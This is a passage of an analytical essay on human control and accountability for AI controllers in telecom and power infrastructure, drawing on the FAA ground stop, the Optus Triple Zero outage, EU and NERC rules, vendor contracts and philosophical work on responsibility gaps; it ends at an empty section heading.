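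The same thing could happen with energy saving. Suppose the policy sets a minimum level of service for each area each night and lets the controller switch off the least-used cells above that minimum. If those cells are all around one village, the controller could switch them off every night for a year without breaking a limit, and the same few hundred people would always get the worst service the policy allows. Staff would find nothing wrong in a single night's log, but if they looked at the whole year, they could see the pattern and add a rule to spread the reduced service across areas.

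Revision works when the operator can tolerate the first occurrence of a problem. It works less well when a flood sends 800 people to a school hall served by one of the cells on tonight's list. The policy could require the controller to hand unfamiliar situations to a person, but the controller would first have to detect that they are unfamiliar. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) warn in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that an AI system in infrastructure may become unpredictable when no adequate rule exists, and may fail to act, fall back on a brittle routine or repeat an earlier response. They would leave such crises to people who set goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation, though those people would still have to recognise the crisis in time.

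Operators can limit the harm from an omission by listing the actions an agent may take rather than the ones it may not. Arjun Nanjundappa of Samsung gives the example of an agent that may change only one network slice (a virtual network reserved for particular services) or restart one network function. Such an agent can take only actions that someone has considered, but it can still take one in circumstances that nobody foresaw, as when it switches off the cell at the school.

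### Policies with unpredictable results

An operator can write a controller's entire policy and still not know how the controller will carry it out. Suppose the policy is to use as little energy as possible while keeping average delay across a region below 50 milliseconds. The region has 9,000 users in a town and 1,000 in a valley. The controller saves the most energy by switching off cells in the valley, where delay rises to 200 milliseconds, while delay in the town stays at 30. The average is 47 milliseconds, which meets the target, but the tenth of users who are in the valley have a service that barely works for calls.

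Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe people in this position as holding "very loose reins", because their general plans go through processes they don't really understand or control. Testing in a simulation of the network, as Nanjundappa recommends, would probably have exposed the problem in the valley, but a simulation covers only the conditions someone puts into it.

A more dependable remedy is to limit outcomes directly. If the policy also requires delay to stay below 100 milliseconds in every area, and something enforces that limit, the operator can predict the worst result for the valley, even though it still can't predict which cells the controller will switch off. Often an operator needs no more foresight than this. But the operator must know which outcomes to limit, and Zhang and colleagues caution that verification, rollback and escalation can't make up for inadequate operational knowledge.

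### When the vendor holds the model and the context

A policy gives an operator control only if the operator can tell how the system applies it. An agent's decisions also depend on a model and on operational context, which includes the network map, records of past incidents, and what the agent has retained from earlier work. Suppose a vendor owns both the model and the context, and updates the model. The operator's policy hasn't changed, but the agent now applies "avoid disruption to business customers" more loosely and restarts equipment during office hours. The operator can see that there are more restarts but not why. It can't test the new model against the old one, and it can restore the earlier behaviour only by asking the vendor.

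Sunay warns that whoever controls the agents' context could influence a network's behaviour more than the company that hosts its core systems, a risk he calls an "intelligence gravity well". He was referring to the large cloud companies, but the argument applies equally to Nokia. Daws (2026) argues in *AI agent libraries risk becoming telecom's new OSS trap* that the lock-in comes more from the libraries of agents and the software bus that connects them than from the model underneath.

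Operators have always depended on suppliers, and few could read the software in their own routers. Nanjundappa argues that they should own the loop in which the agent reasons, acts and observes the result, along with its connections to other tools, its context and memory, its guardrails and its governance, but that they needn't own every component. An operator that owned these parts could replace the model and keep most of what makes the system fit its network. Otherwise, a contractual right to change suppliers may be of little use, because the new supplier would start with no record of how the network behaves.

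Nokia and Ericsson recommend open standards as protection against dependence on one vendor. Standard interfaces would let an operator connect another company's agent, but they alone don't transfer what the old agent had accumulated. Dependence on a vendor also affects what an operator can prove to others. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy operators can safely give an agent if they can't prove what it did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. An operator whose only evidence is the vendor's log would have to rely on the vendor's account of all three.

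### Four hard cases

A protective relay, which disconnects a power line when the current gets too high, acts in milliseconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. Yet the grid operator still seems to be in control of its relays. Other arrangements involve a person in every decision but seem to give the operator much less control. The table shows which parts of effective control staff have in each arrangement.

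| Case | See | Foresee | Change course | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relay that trips in milliseconds | Afterwards | Yes | By changing its setting | Only before the fault |
| A controller staff can stop but cannot predict | Yes | No | By stopping it | Only if harm shows early |
| A controller staff understand but cannot stop in time | Yes | Yes | Not during the event | No |
| An approval that staff never refuse | Unclear | Unclear | On paper | Perhaps |

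The operator controls the relay through its setting. Engineers choose the current at which it trips, can test it, and know what will happen when it trips. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case in aviation, where pilots by default defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. The pilot's duty is to check beforehand that the system will let her do what she ought to do, relying on engineers and inspectors to have done their part. This kind of control works better for one relay than for thousands, because an operator can understand every device on its grid and still fail to foresee what they will do together. In the Iberian blackout, each automatic disconnection helped to trigger the next.

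If staff can stop a controller but can't predict what it will do, they don't know when to stop it. They have to wait for signs of harm, and by then stopping it may not help. They also may not know what stopping it will do, such as whether cells it has switched off will come back on. A stop button gives the operator effective control only where harm appears early and staff can reverse it.

A controller that staff understand but can't stop resembles the relay, but the two differ in what the operator could do beforehand. Suppose staff know that when a certain link fails, the controller will move that link's traffic to another that is already full. The move takes 20 seconds and an override takes two minutes, so staff can only watch. The operator still had control if it could have changed the controller's rule last month and chose not to, but not if only the vendor could change the rule.

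An engineer may have approved 4,000 proposals and refused none because all of them were good. Her record therefore doesn't show whether she would have refused a bad one, which is what matters for control. This is the same counterfactual test as tracking, applied to the engineer instead of the machine. If she would have approved anything, her presence doesn't change what the network does, and the operator has no more control than if the controller acted alone. The operator may be worse off, because it believes that someone is checking.

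### What is left when nobody reviews each decision

An operator that stops reviewing individual decisions gives up the chance to catch a single wrong action before it takes effect. It can keep the other parts of control, but only over groups of decisions. Staff can see patterns across thousands of actions, foresee the range of results that the limits allow, and change the policy or withdraw permissions in time for later decisions. Whether that is enough depends on the worst thing the controller could do within its limits. The operator can find and correct a mistake the next morning if the worst result is a few hours of slow video. But if the controller could cut off a hospital's phone line, correcting the policy afterwards would be too late for the patients, so the operator should require a person's approval for that action or remove the controller's ability to take it.

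Keeping even this much control takes work. Baum and colleagues point out that a million machine-readable justifications that no human can read don't make a system inspectable, so an operator whose system makes a million decisions a day needs tools that summarise them without hiding the patterns that matter. Policy changes also have to reach the controller quickly. If a change requires a week of retraining, the controller will make another seven million decisions under the old policy. Documents can also take the place of control, as when an operator satisfies an auditor with a detailed policy and regular inspections but never changes anything the system does.

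The claim that control through policy works still rests mostly on argument. Baum and colleagues developed their account for one person who supervises one or more agents. A telecom operator usually has agents that negotiate with one another, several people who share the oversight, and an institution in the supervisor's place, and Baum and colleagues state that their account does not yet extend to any of these.

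## Who must answer when the service fails

An operator can lose effective control of a service for a few hours and still owe regulators and users an explanation. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. It depends mostly on who promised the service, regardless of who controlled it at the time. Two recent outages show how this duty works when a contractor is changing the network on the operator's behalf, as an AI agent might, although AI played no part in either.

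### A router in Arkansas

On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for about four hours. L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the agency's communications network, was replacing copper lines with fibre. While one of its technicians was installing a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, messages began to flood the network. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that older equipment received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Radar and radio became unstable at 17 of the 22 regional control centres. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, not all of them because of the ground stop.

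On 1 December, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a preliminary explanation, quoted at length in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When he came back in November, he didn't know the main fibre line had a fault that kept the router from configuring itself. He "ultimately forced it through", and the resulting flood spread from a backup copper line across the network.

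L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent upgrade from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's manufacturer, said soon after the outage that, as far as it knew, the device "did not fail or act improperly", according to International Business Times UK's *FAA Ground Stop*.

### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

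Being responsible for the ground stop can mean several things. One is causal contribution, or helping to bring about the outcome. Machines and cables can do this as well as people. The faulty line, the router's configuration, the forced installation and a network design that let a local flood spread all probably contributed. So did Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, who decided to stop departures, since many of the cancelled flights would otherwise have left.

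To blame someone is to judge that they acted wrongly and deserve criticism for it. Few people would blame Duffy for grounding aircraft when the radar was unreliable, although his decision helped cause the cancellations. The technician is easier to blame, but he didn't know about the fault in the line, and Duffy himself said that L3Harris's technicians at the site lacked adequate equipment to monitor for problems. Whether it is fair to blame someone with so little information is a separate moral question. Bedford avoided that question. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that he told lawmakers "It's all of our fault" about a system he described as broken for 25 years.

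Legal liability means that a law or contract allows someone to claim compensation or impose a penalty. The claimant may have to prove carelessness, or only that a company broke its promise. By early December no one had established liability for the ground stop. Duffy had asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and to audit the FAA's oversight of it. The findings could support a legal claim but wouldn't decide its outcome.

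It was clear within days who had to answer for the failure, long before anyone agreed on the cause. Congress was entitled to an explanation from the FAA, and Bedford and Duffy had to testify. L3Harris had to answer to the FAA, its customer. Passengers bore some of the costs because, according to International Business Times UK, airlines' pledges to pay for hotels and meals generally don't cover a stop ordered by the FAA.

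The same distinctions apply to the congested football cell. Suppose the AI controller changes the handover offset at night and calls drop across a district. The controller is a cause, but it can't pay compensation or answer a regulator's questions. The engineer who was asleep may deserve no blame. The vendor may be liable to the operator if its model was defective. The operator still has to explain the dropped calls to its customers and the regulator, even if nobody did anything wrong.

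### Why the duty stays with the operator

An operator's duties come from laws, licences and contracts with customers. The operator can pay another company to do the work, but it usually still owes the duty unless the regulator or customer agrees to transfer it. A customer who bought a phone service never agreed to pursue the operator's software supplier instead. If outsourcing removed the duty, operators could shed their obligations by outsourcing the tasks most likely to fail, and users would have to work out which of the operator's suppliers had caused the problem.

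An operator has even less scope to hand its duty to an AI agent than to a contractor. A contractor has money, employees who can testify and a reputation to lose. An AI agent has none of these, so no one would be answerable for any duty the operator tried to pass to it.

L3Harris's brochure *FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI) Program* (2025) describes this division for air traffic control. L3Harris operates the network, and the FAA is responsible for managing the airspace. After the ground stop, Duffy told senators, "This was our vendor's error." But when they pressed him on the FAA's role, he acknowledged that the agency should have overseen the contractor better, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Even if he is right about the vendor, that only establishes who caused the failure.

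The FAA will also find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen such a failure. In 2009, a technician from the same contractor, then called Harris, misconfigured a router during another move to fibre and disrupted 129 air traffic facilities. That gave the FAA more reason to check for this kind of failure the next time.

The rule that the duty stays with the operator has exceptions. A law can place duties directly on suppliers, as the EU does for companies that build high-risk AI. On the North American power grid, companies can divide the compliance duties for one function between them, but only through a written agreement registered with the body that enforces the standards, so an operator still can't shift the duty on its own.

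### Who holds the logs

An operator needs evidence to explain an outage, and the contractor may hold most of it. Duffy complained that L3Harris had not handed over its records of the failed installation, saying "I can't get the logs because they own it," according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access and that officials began reviewing the logs at its headquarters the day after the outage, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. Both statements could be true if officials read the logs there without receiving copies. Bedford also told reporters that the FAA had been unable to interview the technician.

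The FAA therefore had to account to Congress for an event whose records and main witness were at L3Harris. It also could not easily replace the company. Duffy said that changing contractors could introduce more risk, and he proposed hiring another firm to monitor L3Harris.

An operator that uses a vendor's AI agent could end up in the same position if only the vendor has records of what information the agent had, which model version was running and which other actions the agent considered.

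### Optus and the emergency calls

On 18 September 2025, Optus, one of Australia's largest telecom operators, upgraded a firewall. For about 14 hours afterwards, many of its customers in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales couldn't reach the emergency number, Triple Zero. Ordinary calls still worked, so the fault was easy to miss. An independent review for Optus's board, led by Kerry Schott, found that 455 emergency calls failed. Authorities linked the outage to at least two deaths.

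Schott found mistakes by both Optus's staff and its contractor Nokia. Nokia's part may matter for any claim between the two companies, but Optus's chief executive had to explain the failure to a Senate inquiry, and the communications regulator, ACMA, opened an investigation into Optus. Australian rules require phone providers to give their customers access to emergency calls, whoever maintains the equipment.

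Optus had already paid penalties of more than A$12 million in 2024 over an outage in November 2023, when 2,145 people couldn't reach Triple Zero. ACMA also found that Optus had failed to carry out 369 welfare checks on people who had tried to call. An operator can therefore breach its duties after an outage as well as by causing one. If an automated change had caused the outage, Optus would still have had to find out who had tried to call and check that they were safe.

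The September outage led Australia to tighten its reporting rules, requiring operators from November 2025 to notify the regulator and the emergency services of such outages in real time. Parliament also gave legal powers to a Triple Zero Custodian, which oversees the emergency-call system and can demand information from the companies in it. These rules would apply equally if an AI agent had carried out the upgrade, because they concern whether calls get through and who is told when they don't.

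### Which infrastructure AI the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act regulates the technology itself, but its main duties for infrastructure apply only to high-risk systems. Few of the controllers that telecom operators use are likely to count as high-risk.

An AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in managing or operating digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "safety component" narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that could injure people or damage property. A member state must also have formally identified the company using the system as critical. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*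 (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the same system falls outside this category when a company without that status uses it.

These are some of the Commission's examples:

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising a telecom network or predicting its load | No | It improves the service but has no direct safety function |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Yes | It protects people and the building |
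| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It limits physical harm to road users |
| Forecasting electricity demand to optimise a grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions of the grid |
| Warning grid staff of a possible outage, as one of several precautions | No | It doesn't act, and safety doesn't depend on it |

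The controller for the football cell would therefore almost certainly not be high-risk, nor would one that switches off cells to save energy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved the law further in this direction. Its preamble states that functions that solely serve performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation are not safety functions.

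AI controllers for power grids are harder to classify. Suppose one connects shunt reactors when voltage rises, as staff in Spain had to do by hand in April 2025. If its purpose is to stop high voltage from damaging equipment, and no independent system would do so, it looks like a safety component. If separate relays already protect the equipment and the controller only helps maintain the power supply, its status is much less clear, even though a blackout can kill people.

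The Commission classifies an AI system by its intended purpose, so an operator can't escape the high-risk category by adding a person who approves each action. The Commission also assesses agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so dividing the work among several AI agents doesn't help either. An operator that gives an ordinary optimiser a protective job can take on the legal duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

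This approach is weak because a system's purpose is a poor guide to how much harm its failure can do. The Commission treats a traffic-control system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could delay ambulances. A network optimiser that cut off emergency calls could keep an ambulance from setting out at all, yet it would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

*Managing AI use in telecom infrastructures* (van der Vorst, Jelicic and colleagues, 2020), an older proposal for the Dutch telecom regulator, bases a system's risk on how autonomous and predictable it is, what it can do and how much of the network it can affect. A central controller for a national network would score far higher than one that tunes a single setting at one base station. The argument for the EU's narrower test is that it limits costs. The amending regulation's preamble warns that an unclear definition could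 extend the high-risk rules beyond what the risk justifies. Telecom operators automate many harmless tasks.

None of this is final. The European Commission wrote its draft before the July amendment, and the general part of that draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

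Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

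Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which in infrastructure is normally the operator. The deployer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using the system until the risk is dealt with.

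Neither article requires a person to approve each action, so an operator could comply even when a controller acts in milliseconds, as long as staff have a suitable way to supervise it. But an operator that appoints an overseer without the authority to stop the system would breach Article 26, even if the vendor designed the system well.

The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only logs under its control, so this duty may not cover logs the vendor stores. The AI Act also requires the vendor to keep logs, but an operator that wants copies immediately after an outage should include that requirement in the contract.

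These duties do not apply yet, because the July amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for this kind of infrastructure AI. A system already in service by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption also covers further units of an existing model installed after the deadline, as long as the design stays the same. An operator that buys a high-risk controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years outside these rules. Vendors and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining a model changes its design significantly.

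### Boards and control rooms

Operators already have duties under other laws, some of which also apply to particular people inside the company. The EU's NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity rules for telecom networks, cloud providers, electricity companies and others. Under Article 20, the management body, such as the board, must approve the operator's measures against cybersecurity risks and oversee how the company carries them out. Its members must take training. National law must allow the management body to be held liable if the operator fails to take the measures the directive requires.

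NIS2 covers accidents as well as attacks that compromise the availability of a service, so a controller that cuts off a city by mistake could cause a reportable incident. That doesn't make directors liable for every outage. The directive requires appropriate and proportionate measures, which must also cover security risks from direct suppliers. A board that had insisted on tests, limits and a recovery plan would be in a far better position than one that relied on the vendor's sales claims.

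NIS2 also sets deadlines for reporting significant incidents. The operator must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, normally within a month of that notification, a final report that includes the likely root cause. An operator still in a dispute with its vendor over access to logs would struggle to identify that cause.

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, subject to a federal regulator's approval. One of them, TOP-001, requires the transmission operator, the company that runs part of the grid, to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by instructing others. The company must also ensure that grid conditions are assessed at least every 30 minutes. Software or a contractor can do the assessment, but the company is in breach if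 it doesn't happen.

TOP-001 also requires the company to give control-room staff the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of its control equipment, its monitoring tools and the communication channels that connect them. Suppose a vendor wants to start updating the AI tool that staff use to monitor voltage, and the time is five o'clock on a cold winter afternoon. If the update would take the tool out of service, the staff on shift must have the authority to refuse it until demand falls.

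A similar rule might have helped the FAA. When asked why the work in Arkansas took place on a busy Friday afternoon, Duffy said his department had expected work at a remote site to have little or no effect on national airspace. Someone in a control centre with a veto over the work might have made the same assumption, but would at least have known the installation was under way when the radar began to fail.

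### Official advice on AI in operational technology

An operator can assign responsibility clearly without a NERC standard. The most direct official advice on how to do so is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers. The agencies state that the advice is voluntary and creates no new requirements.

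The agencies write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Functional safety here means protecting people and property from physical harm. The agencies reason that people make the tools that keep equipment safe, and that AI tools are no different. This rules out treating an AI system as the responsible party, but it doesn't settle whether the responsible human is the engineer on shift, the manager who bought the system or the developer who trained it.

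The agencies tell operators to define roles in advance. Everyone who develops, deploys, runs or maintains the AI should know what they are expected to do, so that an incident doesn't lead to confusion over responsibility and liability. Operators should agree these roles with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any company that integrates or manages the system. The agencies also recommend logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from those of users and other machines. Otherwise, if the system used an engineer's account, she might appear to have made a change she never saw.

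The rest of the guidance covers technical and organisational practice, including human decisions and failsafes. Because it focuses on physical harm, it fits a power station better than a mobile network, where the worst outcome is often that people can't communicate. Although the guidance is voluntary, a court or regulator could use it after an accident as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

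### What a contract can divide

Operators and vendors can agree in advance how to share the cost of a failure. When Fierce Network asked who is liable if an AI system makes a change that causes an outage, Nokia and Ericsson gave much the same answer, that liability depends on the design of the deployment, the commercial agreements, the authority granted to the agent, the applicable law and the facts of the incident. Both also stressed the need for an audit trail. Their answer is accurate, but it gives an operator no default to rely on if its contract doesn't cover the failure.

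If the operator sets the agent's permissions, as both companies want, a vendor can argue in its defence that the agent did only what the operator allowed.

A contract could make the vendor pay when an agent goes beyond its limits and the operator pay when the limits were too loose. But some failures fit neither description. Suppose the operator allows an agent to restart a router whenever it stops responding. The agent misreads a healthy router as dead and restarts it at noon, cutting off a hospital. The permission was reasonable and restarting was a permitted type of action, but the vendor's model was wrong about the router's condition. The contract should specify who pays in such a case and which records will show what information the agent had.

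Vendors usually limit how much they could owe. Suppose an operator pays €3 million a year for an AI controller, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. A faulty update cuts off 400,000 customers for a day:

| Cost to the operator | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation of €10 per customer | €4 million |
| Repairs and extra staff | €2 million |
| Revenue from customers who leave | €5 million |
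| Regulator's fine | €6 million |
| Total | €17 million |
| Most the vendor has to pay | €3 million |
| Left with the operator | €14 million |

The figures are invented, but a cap of this kind is common and has a sensible purpose. A vendor that earns €3 million from a network can't insure all the business that depends on it without charging much more. The operator can negotiate a higher cap, buy insurance or limit what the controller may do. Limiting the controller also protects the operator's customers.

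Compensation from the vendor wouldn't cover every consequence of a failure, even if the contract set no cap. Some legal systems restrict agreements that make someone else pay a regulator's fine. The operator may also lose customers no matter who was at fault, and a payment from the vendor to the operator doesn't help a person who couldn't call an ambulance.

Other contract terms help the operator explain a failure and stop it from happening again. CISA and its partners suggest requiring vendors to disclose the AI features in their products and to warn operators when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should also control when AI features can be disabled. The ground stop suggests adding a right to copies of the logs within hours and a right to interview the contractor's staff. A dispute over who pays can last for years, but an operator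 covered by NIS2 has only 24 hours to send its first warning.

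## Whether blame is fair when control is missing

An operator can be accountable for an outage even if no one acted wrongly, but blame is fair only if someone did. If an AI controller cuts off a district in a way that no one foresaw or could have stopped, there may be nobody who deserves blame.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause more and more harms of this kind. He started from the premise that people can fairly be held responsible for an action only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives.

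With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The manual describes what the machine will do, so a user who follows it takes over control from the manufacturer. Matthias applies this even to a candle. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible, because everyone knows how candles burn. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

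Learning upsets this arrangement because a learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so no manual can describe exactly what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this particular wait. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors, because it learns which actions work by trying ones that may fail.

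Matthias doesn't think people can make up for this by supervising. The machine may have information they lack, or it may handle too many variables too quickly, as when it controls 16 lifts in a building with 90 floors. He also doubts that society will give up such machines. He concludes that there will be a responsibility gap, in which blame seems due for a harm but no person can fairly be blamed for it.

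Suppose the controller for the football cell keeps learning after installation. At three in the morning it tries a handover offset it has never used, and 200 calls drop. The vendor's programmers wrote a sound learning algorithm, the operator's radio manager installed it as instructed, and the engineer on shift had no warning. On Matthias's argument, all of them have a good excuse.

### The decision to deploy

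The manager has the weakest excuse. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control at the moment of the crash, but we blame him for setting off exhausted. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reason similarly about a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. She can be blamed for a crash because she should have known better than to release it. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

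This objection works only if the decision to deploy was bad. If the radio manager tested the controller for months, allowed it to experiment only within narrow limits and had good reason to expect fewer dropped calls overall, then she took a reasonable risk, and the 200 dropped calls don't change that. A gap can therefore remain, but only if the decision was careful.

Matthias also asks for more foresight than fair blame usually requires. He rejects the reply that manufacturers can predict a learning machine statistically, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. His example is a prediction that 97% of lifts will run within 1% of their best performance. But a driver who speeds past a school doesn't know which child might step into the road, and we still blame him if he hits one. Likewise, an operator that knows one experiment in 500 drops calls knows enough to decide whether to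 allow experiments near a hospital. It could also buy a controller that stops learning before it enters service, so that staff can test the version they will use.

### Four responsibility gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of several gaps. They distinguish four, which this table applies to infrastructure:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | Calls drop, and everyone involved has a good excuse |
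| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | An engineer can't tell a colleague why the controller chose an offset |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain itself to the public | An agency must answer to parliament, but only its contractor understands the software |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Managers track energy savings, and nobody thinks it is their job to check emergency calls |

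All of these gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large organisations have always caused harms to which many people each contributed a little. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The FAA had something like a public accountability gap in November 2026, when it had to explain the ground stop to Congress while L3Harris held the records. AI makes such gaps more likely by involving more companies in each decision and making the decision harder to understand.

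The distinction matters because a remedy for one gap may not help with another. A tool that explains the controller's choice the next morning lets the engineer answer her colleague, but that doesn't mean anyone could have predicted the choice the night before. Teaching managers a system's limits and their own duty to prevent harm does more to address the gap in blame, because a trained manager can no longer plead ignorance if she deploys the system where it is likely to fail.

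### Is there really a gap?

*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* includes in its survey the view of some philosophers who doubt that technology creates responsibility gaps at all. One argument is that a gap seems to appear only when people use the word "responsibility" for several different moral questions and treat an AI tool as an agent. On this view, responsibility for the dropped calls falls on the vendor that designed the experiments, the manager who allowed them and the operator, which owes its customers an explanation, with none left for the controller.

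This is a good reason not to blame the machine, but it doesn't mean that a person is to blame when everyone made a reasonable choice. A sceptic can reply that the dropped calls were an accident, like damage from lightning, and that it is a mistake to feel that someone must be to blame. But if 200 people lost their calls because of an experiment they never agreed to, the loss seems less like lightning damage than the sceptic suggests, because someone decided to expose them to the risk.

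Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that AI can create gaps in culpability but deny that this is new or troubling. Bridges sometimes collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. They argue that the same can hold for AI if its makers reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person and keep failures as rare as the technology allows.

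Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object that this standard leaves engineers to judge how much care is enough. Experts may honestly believe they did all that anyone could expect, while the public reasonably expects more. Courts have faced this problem in medicine and have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions about whether another doctor was negligent. There is also less agreement about what counts as reasonable care for a learned network controller than for a bridge.

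### Paying victims without blaming anyone

People harmed by a failure often need money more than someone to blame, and they can be compensated without finding a culprit. Matthias himself describes a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and slow radio signals. Nobody is at fault, so society shares the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents. Operators could similarly pay into a fund that compensates customers whenever an AI controller causes an outage.

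A no-fault compensation fund would spare customers from having to prove whose mistake had cut them off. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that it would leave other problems unsolved. Blame expresses that someone has been wronged and reinforces shared standards, and the prospect of it gives people a reason to be careful. A rich company may treat compensation as a running cost, and a manager whose reckless risk causes no provable harm pays nothing. These are reasons to blame people who acted badly as well as compensate victims, but not to blame someone when nobody acted badly.

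### The moral crumple zone

A person can also take the blame for something they barely controlled. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the person nearest to a technological system protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

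The staff on duty also had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. The presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but stated early in its report that the incident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the staff made mistakes that worsened the accident, but she objects that this account left out people with more control over the conditions. Designers had built a control room that hid the state of the plant. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the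 reactor running, and they had told workers to cut corners on valve tests. Regulators had paid too little attention to valve maintenance.

A defender of the commission could point out that the automatic system would probably have coped if the staff had left the pumps alone. That makes their action an important cause, but they aren't very blameworthy because their instruments gave them a reason to do what they did. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how often it occurs.

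### Both failures in one outage

The same outage can involve both a responsibility gap, where there is nobody to blame for a harm, and a moral crumple zone, where one person gets too much of the blame. This is because people at different levels of an organisation have different excuses and different power to use them.

In the case of the 200 dropped calls, the engineer on shift saw an alarm but took 40 minutes to act on it because she had a dozen others to deal with. Her employer gave her a formal warning. Above her, the radio manager had relied on the vendor's tests, the vendor on the operator to check local conditions, and the director who approved the purchase on both. All three could offer a plausible excuse, so nobody answered for the decision to let a controller experiment on live calls. The warning also made the matter look settled, which gave the people above her less reason to examine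 their own decisions.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that blaming the driver alone is too simple. Uber chose to test unfinished technology on public roads, and Arizona's authorities allowed it in order to attract technology companies, so both seem to deserve some of the blame. The driver may still have been negligent, but if the law treats her negligence as the whole explanation, she also takes the blame for Uber's and Arizona's choices.

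### Kiro and the deleted environment

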